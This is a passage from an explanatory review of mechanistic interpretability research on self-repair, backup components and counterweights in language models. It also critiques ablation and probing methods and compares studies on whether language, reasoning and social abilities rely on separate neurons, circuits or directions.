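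Gong and colleagues ranked all 141 heads other than the name movers. Their ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. The 94.1% figure can make the ranking look better than it is, because only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups. Its average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms near the top of the list, was 0.557 out of 1 because many other heads also ranked highly. Some of these could be undocumented backups.

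The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model to a similar degree. When they removed these instead, they could not recover the backups, and the figure fell to 40%. Normalisation did not explain the result, since holding it fixed raised the figure from 94.1% to 98.3%.

To test whether the top eight heads were responsible for the repair, they removed the name movers again but froze these eight at their original outputs, so that the heads could not respond. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation between runs. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57.

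The evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with how much repair each head provided in 12 further cases across four mechanisms. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. They also looked for backups to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in eight other models. The heads they selected always completed the circuit better than random heads, but did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. The method also requires knowing the primary components in advance.

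### Repair as a counterweight that was already there

The backups in the name task were already active before anyone removed the name movers, contributing 0.57. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components are active all along. An ablation can't reveal this, because it compares only two states of the model, with and without the component. Their alternative is to vary the component's signal gradually.

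They asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the lead of the right verdict over the wrong one, and Ahmad and colleagues call these the core. They describe the core's signal by a dose λ:

- λ = 1 is the core's normal activation on the statement.
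- λ = 0 is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements of the pair.
- λ = −1 is its activation on the opposite statement.

Ordinary ablations also fit on this scale, as the neuron in the first example shows. Its activation is 11 for true statements and 9 for false ones. For a true statement, the activation at dose λ is 10 + λ. Mean ablation sets it to 10, which is a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of −10, ten times as far from the midpoint as a complete reversal of the signal, which is a dose of −1. For a false statement, the activation is 10 − λ, so zero ablation is a dose of +10 and strengthens the correct signal tenfold. Experimenters who use these methods do not choose the dose, which can differ from one pair of statements to the next.

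Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component contributes to the right verdict at each dose. They swapped its activation for the one it has on the opposite statement, with the core held at the matching dose, and recorded how much of the verdict's lead disappeared. They claim that this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

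In the intact model, a neuron with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it works against the right verdict. Its contribution is 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2.5 at λ = −1. Because the contribution is linear in λ, weakening the core by just a tenth already raises it by 0.2. The neuron responds to the core in the same way at every λ, and the ablation only makes that response visible. Someone who compared only the intact model with λ = 0 might mistake the response for repair.

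A counterweight can support the right answer even in the intact model. With own = 3 and γ = −2, it contributes 1 before the ablation (λ = 1) and 3 after it (λ = 0). The backup name movers similarly help in the intact model and help more after the ablation.

The slope also measures interaction. If components contributed independently, every slope would be zero. B has a negative slope in the OR case, because it contributes more when A is missing, and a positive slope in the AND case.

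Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components, mostly single neurons, that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The share of counterweights may not be as high among components chosen in another way.

Ahmad and colleagues separately tested whether the relationship is a straight line, since a nonzero slope does not establish this. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve could fit as well. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off.

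The model's parameters gave some independent support. The more closely a component's input weights matched what the core writes to the residual stream, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked. Seven of the ten heads that could be tested in the name task followed the law, all as counterweights.

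### What would decide between the accounts

Both accounts predict that a later component contributes more after the ablation. If the later component is a backup that switches on when the earlier component fails, its contribution should stay flat through small reductions in the earlier component's signal and then rise. If it is a counterweight, its contribution should rise as soon as that signal weakens.

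The result at a dose of ½ favours counterweights, at least for the true-or-false task. A decisive version of the experiment would use many more doses, especially between ½ and 1, where a late switch would be easiest to distinguish from a linear response. It would also need to test components already identified as backups, such as the heads that Gong and colleagues found in other models. Ahmad and colleagues chose most of their components by the words those components promote or suppress, so they may not have tested a backup that behaves like a switch.

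In a related result, Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew when they removed more of the name movers. This is evidence against a single switch that operates only when all three are gone, but removing whole heads is too coarse to show whether the backups respond gradually to the loss of each one.

If most backups are counterweights, researchers could find them by making small changes to an intact model, and could predict roughly how much an ablation will understate a component's role. If some are true switches, researchers would have to disable the primary components before they could rule out a hidden backup. Ablation effects would not be additive in either case. In the models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both affected the later components more than the sum of the effects of weakening each one alone.

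### Removing one direction does not remove the information

Redundancy can also occur within a single layer. In a common experiment, researchers train a probe to read a variable from the activations, remove the direction the probe uses, and check whether the model still performs its task. They often take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the variable, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

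*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows. Suppose the variable y is stored twice, so that the activations are (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, but y is still present in both cases. The experiment tests whether the model depends on one particular direction, not whether it depends on the variable.

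The remedy in the title is a quick check of whether a new probe, trained on the activations after the ablation, can still decode the variable. Jiang did this for several small networks, including transformers, on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s so far (parity) or how deeply its brackets nest. The new probe was as accurate as the original in every combination of task and network that Jiang checked. This was true even in the transformer trained on brackets, where removing one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third.

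In a stricter test, researchers train a linear probe, remove its direction, and train another on what remains, repeating this until no linear probe does better than chance. They then remove all of these directions together while the model runs. Deleting many directions can do damage regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

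This reversed many of the conclusions. On parity and a task about permutations, removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. In the tenth combination, the loss averaged 46% but varied widely between training runs. In two larger pretrained models, with 130 and 160 million parameters, the parity losses were 89% and 71%.

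The bracket task shows why the comparison with random directions is necessary. The procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in layers with only 128, and removing 100 random directions reduced performance by 31% to 64%. In a fairer comparison using 32 directions, removing the probes' directions reduced the transformer's performance by 83%, while removing random ones reduced it by 4%.

Even this test does not always remove all the information about the variable. In the pretrained models, the procedure hit its limit before reaching chance in 12 of 16 cases. Even when it reaches chance, the variable may survive in a form that no linear probe can read. In one training run on parity, the procedure reached chance after removing 23 directions, yet the model still solved the task just as well. The model may have used such a form, or it may not have needed the variable at that layer.

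### Training models to show larger ablation effects

If redundancy makes trained models hard to study, training might be able to reduce it. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried this by making every layer predict the next token. Ordinary training computes the prediction error only after the last layer. Kerce used

total loss = final loss + 0.1 × (weighted sum of the losses at the earlier layers)

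with larger weights for later layers. The idea is that a layer that must make progress on its own has less opportunity to duplicate the work of others. A control model had the same architecture and training data but only the final loss. Both models also kept token identity in a separate stream that no layer could change, and had gates that could switch off individual heads.

Kerce ablated pairs of heads by zeroing their output and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

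| Task | Test cases | Change with per-layer losses | Change in the control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the right capitalisation | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Matching a pronoun to a gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% |

Kerce summarises these results as effects 5 to 23 times larger than the control model's. The 23 comes from the last row, where the ablation slightly improved the answers. The standard deviation across those 50 cases was 6.32%, so the average of 1.15% has a standard error of about 0.9%, and the true effect may well be zero. The control model's average is also indistinguishable from zero, so the ratio between the two averages has little meaning.

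The standard deviation is more informative. It was only 0.63% in the control model, so individual answers depended much more on these heads when training included the per-layer losses. The capitalisation result is consistent with this, although it is based on eight cases.

It is less clear whether the extra losses prevented self-repair. The ablated heads are all in layer 5, the last of the six layers, so no later attention layer could have compensated for their loss in either model. The control model's small effects could mean that earlier layers had already done the same work, or that the last feed-forward block adjusted. Ablating heads in the early layers would be a better test. A larger effect also does not show that a group of heads is a module, since a fragile model would show large effects too.

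The models are very small, with six layers of six heads each, and Kerce does not claim that the method would immediately scale to large ones. The main extra computation comes from scoring the whole vocabulary at every layer during training. With 768 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens, each scoring takes about 38 million multiplications per token processed, compared with about 7 million for an ordinary transformer layer. A six-layer model would then need roughly 270 million multiplications per training token instead of 80 million. The relative increase would be smaller in wider models, because the computation in a layer grows with the square of the width, while the computation for scoring grows only in proportion to it. After training, the model needs only the final prediction, so running it takes no more computation than it would without the method.

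## Whether different abilities rely on different neurons

The ablations described so far mostly tested how much one behaviour depends on one component. To show that an ability has its own module, an experimenter must also show that the module matters little for other abilities. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they infer how the brain is organised from injuries, and researchers who study language models have borrowed their reasoning and some of their methods.

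### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, damage to part A impairs task 1 and spares task 2. For example, a patient with damage to the brain's language areas may struggle to form sentences but still solve logic problems. A may be a module for task 1, but the same result can occur if task 1 is more easily disrupted than task 2. Suppose both tasks draw on one pool of 100 interchangeable neurons, and task 1 needs 90 of them while task 2 needs 50. Destroying any 20 neurons then stops task 1 and spares task 2, although no neuron is specific to either task.

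A double dissociation adds a second result, in which damage to part B impairs task 2 and spares task 1. The single pool cannot produce both results, because any damage that stops task 2 leaves fewer than 50 neurons, which is also too few for task 1.

The inference from a double dissociation to separate modules needs four premises:

1. Each lesion removes one part's contribution and leaves the rest of the system working as before.
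2. Task 1 measures one function and task 2 measures another.
3. A difference in difficulty, or in the amount of damage, could not produce the two opposite results.
4. Only separate modules for the two functions could produce them.

A double dissociation is good evidence for premise 3, but the other premises need separate evidence. In a language model, premise 1 fails if other components compensate for the lesion, and premise 2 fails if the tasks also differ in some irrelevant way, such as the format of the answer.

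Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Suppose neurons 1 to 70 serve task 1 and neurons 31 to 100 serve task 2. Destroying neurons 1 to 20 impairs only task 1, and destroying neurons 81 to 100 impairs only task 2. But both tasks use neurons 31 to 70, which are 40 of the 70 neurons that serve each task. This double dissociation shows that the tasks do not depend on exactly the same neurons, but they may still share most of them.

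### Double dissociations without matching modules

Plaut (1995) gave a well-known counterexample in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*. He studied a small neural network that derived a written word's meaning, then its pronunciation from that meaning. One pathway produced a first estimate of the meaning, and a "clean-up" pathway corrected it. Damage to the first pathway mainly impaired abstract words, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway mainly impaired concrete ones. But the network had no module for either kind of word. Concrete words depended more on the clean-up pathway because their richer meanings in this model gave it more information to use.

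Plaut also compared lesions of the same size in the same place, which differed only in the connections they happened to remove. Their effects varied widely, so a double dissociation between two individual patients could be partly due to chance.

One reply is that the double dissociation correctly showed that the two pathways had different functions, and that the mistake would be to name the pathways after the tasks. Defenders also treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, so a counterexample weakens it in a particular case only if the alternative explanation is plausible there. Accidental effects are easier to rule out in artificial networks, where researchers can repeat a lesion on thousands of examples and in several models.

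Jonas and Kording (2017) raised a different objection in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They removed single transistors from a simulated processor and checked whether it could still start each of several video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording argue that calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be grossly misleading, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game.

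A defender could answer that single transistors are too small a unit and that whole games are poor tests of a processor's functions. One could also test the conclusion on new games, since removing a transistor that served a particular type of game should stop other games of that type from running. The equivalent test in a language model is to select neurons using one task and then ablate them during a different task that supposedly requires the same ability.

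### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran this test on a large scale. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code.
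- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as judging whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

Han and colleagues assign tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each brain network in general. They acknowledge that many of these particular tasks have not been tested against brain responses.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The researchers used six instruction-tuned models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it answered both prompts correctly, and included a task only if it did so at least 60% of the time. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

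They then scored every feed-forward neuron by attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching without a separate run for each neuron. For one pair of prompts, a neuron's score is

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the right answer's lead over the alternative answer grows as the neuron's activation increases. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative prompt, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the lead, the score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Replacing the original activation with the alternative one should reduce the lead by about 1. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts or doesn't affect the answer.

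For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They defined the overlap of two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If each set has 2,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain share about 457 neurons, and two in different domains share about 117. Two random sets would share about 2, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

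All six models showed the difference between domains. Han and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four clusters by their overlap, without using the domain labels. The clusters matched the domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but only language also had a substantial number in the early layers.

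### What happened when they ablated the neurons

To test the neurons' causal role, Han and colleagues selected the top neurons for one task and, during a second task, replaced their activations with their values on that task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains | Accuracy lost when other domains' neurons were ablated |
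|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Ablating language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and ablating reasoning neurons hardly affected language. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating social reasoning neurons affected other social tasks more than other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction of the ablation test.

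The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9, and the overlap about 11%. Some formal tasks are also close variants of each other. For instance, four of the nine arithmetic tasks repeat another four with the numbers written as words.

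The size of the losses also depends on the type of ablation. The main test is a form of resample ablation, which can add misleading information as well as remove information. When Han and colleagues also tried replacing the activations with averages in one model, the within-domain loss fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Losses across domains were at most 1 point, so the difference between domains remained. The selected neurons can change the answer, but the model kept most of its accuracy without their signals, perhaps because other components compensate.

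The comparison with averages also addresses a weakness in the main test. That test swaps activations between two similar prompts, so it can miss anything a neuron contributes equally to both, such as helping the model recognise an addition problem. The language neurons could contribute to arithmetic in this way. Replacing their activations with averages or zeros would disrupt such a contribution, but doing so lowered performance in the other domains by less than 1 point. This is better evidence that the selected language neurons do little for reasoning, although the selection may have left out neurons that both domains need.

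### Similar wording and similar computation

Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary, such as words for objects and materials in physical tasks, or for people and feelings in social tasks. The overlap in neurons might therefore reflect the topic of a prompt more than the reasoning it requires.

Han and colleagues tried to rule this out by measuring the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence representations from a model called SBERT. When they clustered the tasks by these similarities, the agreement with the four domains was between 0.04 and 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Using regression, they also found that two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than two equally similar tasks from different domains. This held for all four measures, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47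 with the other three, so sentence meaning seems to explain part of the domain effect.

These measures may also miss a shared method of answering. Seven of the nine physical tasks show the model two solved examples, one for each possible answer, such as "absorbs" and "reflects". Three of the social tasks also show two solved examples. A neuron that helps copy the right label from the examples could improve performance on many of these tasks without contributing to physical or social reasoning.

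Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% in the other three domains. Guessing would be expected to get 25%, but GPT-2 did worse in those domains because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across domains, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.57. Han and colleagues conclude that the pattern in the large models depends on the models' ability to do the tasks and is not simply a product of the datasets.

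They describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any of the large models, but their effect sizes are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others. Even without the language tasks, GPT-2's effect size is 0.17. If a model gives the same answer to both prompts, attribution patching has little difference in behaviour to attribute, and the neurons it ranks highest may be mostly noise. The larger models are probably also better at representing what the prompts mean, so the comparison does not fully separate reasoning from topic.

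### Circuits for formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion using circuits. They started from a distinction in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023). Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including grammar and word forms. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might have better functional abilities if the two competences were as separate in them as they are in the human brain.

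In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for this separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and pluralising an invented word ("one trult, two trults"), and five functional ones, such as tracking which object is in which box and naming a country's capital.

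For each task they ranked the connections between the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks by estimated importance. They then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked connections that could perform the task almost as well as the whole model. To test a candidate circuit, they ran the model on the normal prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from a contrasting prompt. They measured the result as

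faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted model's score) / (whole model's score − corrupted model's score)

where the corrupted model is the whole model run on the contrasting prompt. For "The keys on the cabinet", the score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. Suppose it is 0.8 for the whole model, −0.8 for the corrupted model and 0.56 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then 1.36/1.6 = 0.85, which is the threshold Hanna and colleagues used. The circuits contained between 0.71% of the model's connections, for subject-verb agreement, and 3.00%, for a task about the colours of objects.

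The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with one another, whereas they should overlap heavily if formal competence had its own network. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Some narrower groups of tasks had more overlap. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and those for three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27.

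Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without linguistic structure, simple sums and repeating the last of four random tokens, to test whether the circuits for functional tasks overlap with those for formal tasks only because their prompts are written in language. The circuits for the added tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for formal tasks. Every circuit also included all the feed-forward blocks, but removing the connections common to all the circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

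They then measured cross-task faithfulness by using the circuit for one task to perform another. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. When one task was formal and the other functional, it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they clustered the tasks by which circuits performed them best, the formal tasks formed their own group. The separation was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from individual neurons.

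However, even the higher figures are low. In the example above, a faithfulness of 0.11 corresponds to a score of −0.8 + 0.11 × 1.6 = −0.62, so the model would still strongly favour the wrong verb. The circuit for one formal task typically recovers a little of the model's performance on another, but not enough to perform that task.

### Why overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree

Overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends on what the connections do. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share only 10. Their overlap is 10/190, or about 5%. But if those 10 account for most of the performance on both tasks, either circuit could perform much of the other's task. Now suppose the circuits share 90 connections, so their overlap is 90/110, or about 82%. If the second task depends entirely on a connection that the first circuit lacks, the first circuit's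 cross-task faithfulness could be zero.

A difference in size also lowers overlap. If a circuit of 25 connections lies entirely inside one of 100, the overlap is only 25%. Cross-task faithfulness could then be high in one direction and low in the other.

Redundancy is another possible cause. If two routes through the model can each copy a name from earlier in the prompt, the circuit for one task may include the first route while the circuit for another task includes the second. The circuits could then perform each other's tasks even though they copy the name through different connections.

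Hanna and colleagues consider both measures valid, but argue that faithfulness, unlike overlap, gives more weight to connections with a larger causal effect. However, as with the circuit benchmark described earlier, a circuit can score higher on faithfulness by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The researchers also used only one faithfulness threshold, 85%, and note that a different one could change the results.

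### Functional localisers

Neuroscientists often use a functional localiser to find specialised brain regions. They scan people in two conditions, only one of which requires the ability of interest, and look for regions that respond more in that condition. For example, they find the language network by comparing brain responses when people read sentences and when they read lists of invented words.

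AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues adapted this method in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They selected the units in a language model whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of invented words. Zeroing these units impaired performance on language tasks. Their results for mathematical and social reasoning were mixed.

Jamaa and colleagues, who built on this method, describe how it scores a unit:

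t = (mean in condition 1 − mean in condition 2) / √(variance 1/n_1 + variance 2/n_2)

where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of prompts. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 5 in one condition and 3 in the other, with a variance of 4 in both. With 100 prompts per condition, t is about 7.1, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 10 per condition, t is about 2.2, and roughly 2% of units with no real preference would score at least that high. This matters when a model has many thousands of units and the experimenter keeps the top 1%.

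A high score, like a successful probe, does not show that the model uses the difference. Hanna and colleagues also worry that the method may select a few outlier neurons whose activations are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Zeroing these neurons could do widespread damage to the model. Dividing by the variance makes the method less likely to select them, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 20 does not change t.

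Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested whether the selected units have a causal role in reasoning. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. For theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, they compared 10 stories about a person with a false belief with 10 about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. They then set the top-scoring 1% of units, the bottom-scoring 1% or a random 1% to zero.

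Zeroing the top units did not impair performance significantly more than zeroing the others. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the bottom units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the units selected for mathematics impaired performance more than zeroing those selected for theory of mind.

The bottom units could well contribute to arithmetic, which makes their result less surprising. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least involved in the task, but the lowest values of t are strongly negative, so these units responded more to easy sums than to hard ones. The comparison with random units is more informative, and it gives no evidence that the localiser found units specific to either ability. The small number of stories may be partly responsible.

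### Theory of mind and pragmatics

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues improved on this design in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026). They asked whether language models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In people, the two seem to rely partly on the same brain regions.

They had GPT-5 write 100 new prompts for each condition, 1,400 in total, based on stories and games from earlier brain studies. As controls, they used the units with t closest to zero, which avoids the problem with Jamaa and colleagues' bottom units. They applied eight versions of the localiser to 20 models and zeroed at most 1% of each model's units.

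Zeroing the theory-of-mind units reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than zeroing the control units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share units. But zeroing the control units had about three quarters as large an effect on both abilities, so most of the damage was not specific to the theory-of-mind units. In their regression, the effect of zeroing the theory-of-mind units was 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, which exceeded the control effects by only 0.06 and 0.07.

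Three other results make it unclear what the selected units do:

- Their effect on pragmatics was not credibly larger than their effect on general language tests.
- Only three of the eight localisers clearly or marginally outperformed the control. The one based on understanding a speaker's intentions, which one would expect to be most relevant to pragmatics, did not.
- For two of the more successful localisers, zeroing the units impaired the tracking of objects between boxes about as much as it impaired theory of mind and pragmatics.

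Stories about false beliefs usually require a reader to keep track of where objects are and who saw them move. The shared units may therefore support this tracking instead of reasoning about minds.

### How far the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| Study | Models | Parts compared | How the parts were selected | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
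| Han and colleagues | 6, with 24–123 billion parameters | Feed-forward neurons | Top 0.1% by estimated effect on the answer | Overlap, and ablation during other tasks |
| Hanna and colleagues | 5, with 2–8 billion | Mainly connections between heads and blocks | Smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 | Overlap, and performance of other tasks |
| Jamaa and colleagues | 16, with 3–90 billion | Entries in each layer's output | Top 1% by difference in activation | Zeroing |
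| Tsvilodub and colleagues | 20, of various sizes | Entries in each layer's output | At most 1% by difference in activation | Zeroing |

The clearest disagreement is about language. Han and colleagues find a distinct group of language neurons, while Hanna and colleagues find no distinct group of connections for formal tasks. Their figures for the overlap among language tasks are fairly close, at 9.9% in the first study and about 15% in the second. The figures differ more for the overlap between language tasks and other tasks, which was 1.0% in the first and about 11% in the second.

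The number of parts selected may explain some of this. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap between domains rose from 3.0% to 10.2%, while the overlap within domains rose only from 12.9% to 14.1%. The most important neurons are fairly specific to a domain, and less important ones are more widely shared. Hanna and colleagues had to include enough of the model to reproduce 85% of its performance, so they would tend to include more shared parts. However, the two studies' percentages are only roughly comparable, because a connection between two blocks is very different from a neuron.

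The choice of tasks matters too. Han and colleagues' language tasks cover the same five types as Hanna and colleagues' but add three closely related tests of agreement between words such as "this" and "boys". Adding these tests should raise the average overlap, given the finding in the title of Kryvosheieva and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. Han and colleagues' four reasoning domains leave out factual recall and most of the object-tracking tasks that Hanna and colleagues count as functional.

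Model size is a less convincing explanation. Across the six models of Han and colleagues, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap showed no steady trend with size. It was highest at 32 billion parameters and lowest at 24 and 70 billion. But none of Han and colleagues' capable models was as small as those of Hanna and colleagues. Size explains even less of the contrast with Jamaa and colleagues, because the two studies have four models in common. Jamaa and colleagues selected units by how their activations differed, without measuring whether those differences affected the answer. Their negative result is therefore mainly evidence against the localiser, and domain-specific neurons could still exist in those models.

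The causal tests agree with one another better than the overlap figures do. Ablating the small set of neurons for one language task impairs other language tasks much more than it impairs reasoning, and the circuit for one formal task, run on its own, performs other formal tasks slightly better than functional ones. Neither result shows that the relevant parts form a complete module for language. Evidence that social reasoning relies on a separate set of parts is weak in both Han and colleagues' ablations and Tsvilodub and colleagues' localiser experiments.

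A more direct comparison would apply both methods to the same tasks in the same models, with cut-offs ranging from the top 0.1% of parts to a circuit that reproduces most of the model's performance. If language stayed separate only at the strictest cut-offs, it would have a specialised core but depend on widely shared parts. The case for a language module would be much stronger if language stayed separate at every cut-off.

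## Whether modules are neurons, weights or directions

Han and colleagues looked for modules among neurons, while Hanna and colleagues looked mainly among connections. But a network can separate two functions in a way that can't be discovered from any list of neurons. Whether a network looks modular can also depend on how finely the experimenter divides its behaviour.

### Two functions in two neurons

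Suppose a model computes two numbers, a and b, for two unrelated tasks, and stores them in two neurons as

n_1 = (a + b)/√2 and n_2 = (a − b)/√2

Later layers can recover both numbers exactly, because (n_1 + n_2)/√2 = a and (n_1 − n_2)/√2 = b.

Let a = 3 and b = 1. If an experimenter zeroes n_1, later layers read a as 1 and b as −1, so both tasks suffer. If the experimenter zeroes n_2, later layers read both as 2, which is also wrong for both. Each neuron seems to serve both tasks, so the experimenter would conclude that the model has no module for either.

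Removing the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, along which the two neurons rise and fall together, subtracts a/√2 from each neuron and leaves (b/√2, −b/√2). Later layers then read 0 for a but still read b correctly, so only the first task fails. Removing the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, makes only the second task fail. Removing directions therefore produces a perfect double dissociation that removing individual neurons does not.

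Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Suppose two neurons must hold three numbers, a, b and c, and the model stores them along three directions at 120 degrees to one another. No choice of directions can separate all three, because two neurons cannot hold three independent numbers. The arrangement works tolerably if the three are rarely active together. But even when only b is active, removing the direction for a lowers the reading for b by a quarter. In a space with thousands of dimensions, directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so removing one affects the others less.

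### From neurons to rotations to linear maps

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla turn this idea into a series of tests. They look for a matrix Q that rewrites a layer's activations h as z = Qh, and they divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. They allow three kinds of Q:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
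- A rotation can mix neurons but preserves lengths and angles, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces.
- A bounded linear map can also stretch and skew the space, so the blocks may be subspaces at other angles.

A rotation may not be enough. Suppose n_1 = a + 0.6b and n_2 = 0.8b. Later layers can recover b as n_2/0.8 and a as n_1 − 0.75n_2. Zeroing n_1 destroys a and leaves b intact, but zeroing n_2 destroys b and also changes the recovered value of a to a + 0.6b. No rotation fixes this, because the model stores a and b along directions that are not perpendicular, but a linear map that converts the activations back to the pair (a, b) does.

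The bound limits the condition number, which is the map's largest stretch divided by its smallest. The condition number is 2 in this example, but it would be about 10 if the two directions were only about 11 degrees apart. Without a bound, the map could separate two functions by magnifying tiny differences between almost identical directions.

Saha and colleagues score a separation with a dissociation index. They remove each block in turn and measure how much accuracy each task loses. The index is

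smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two collateral losses

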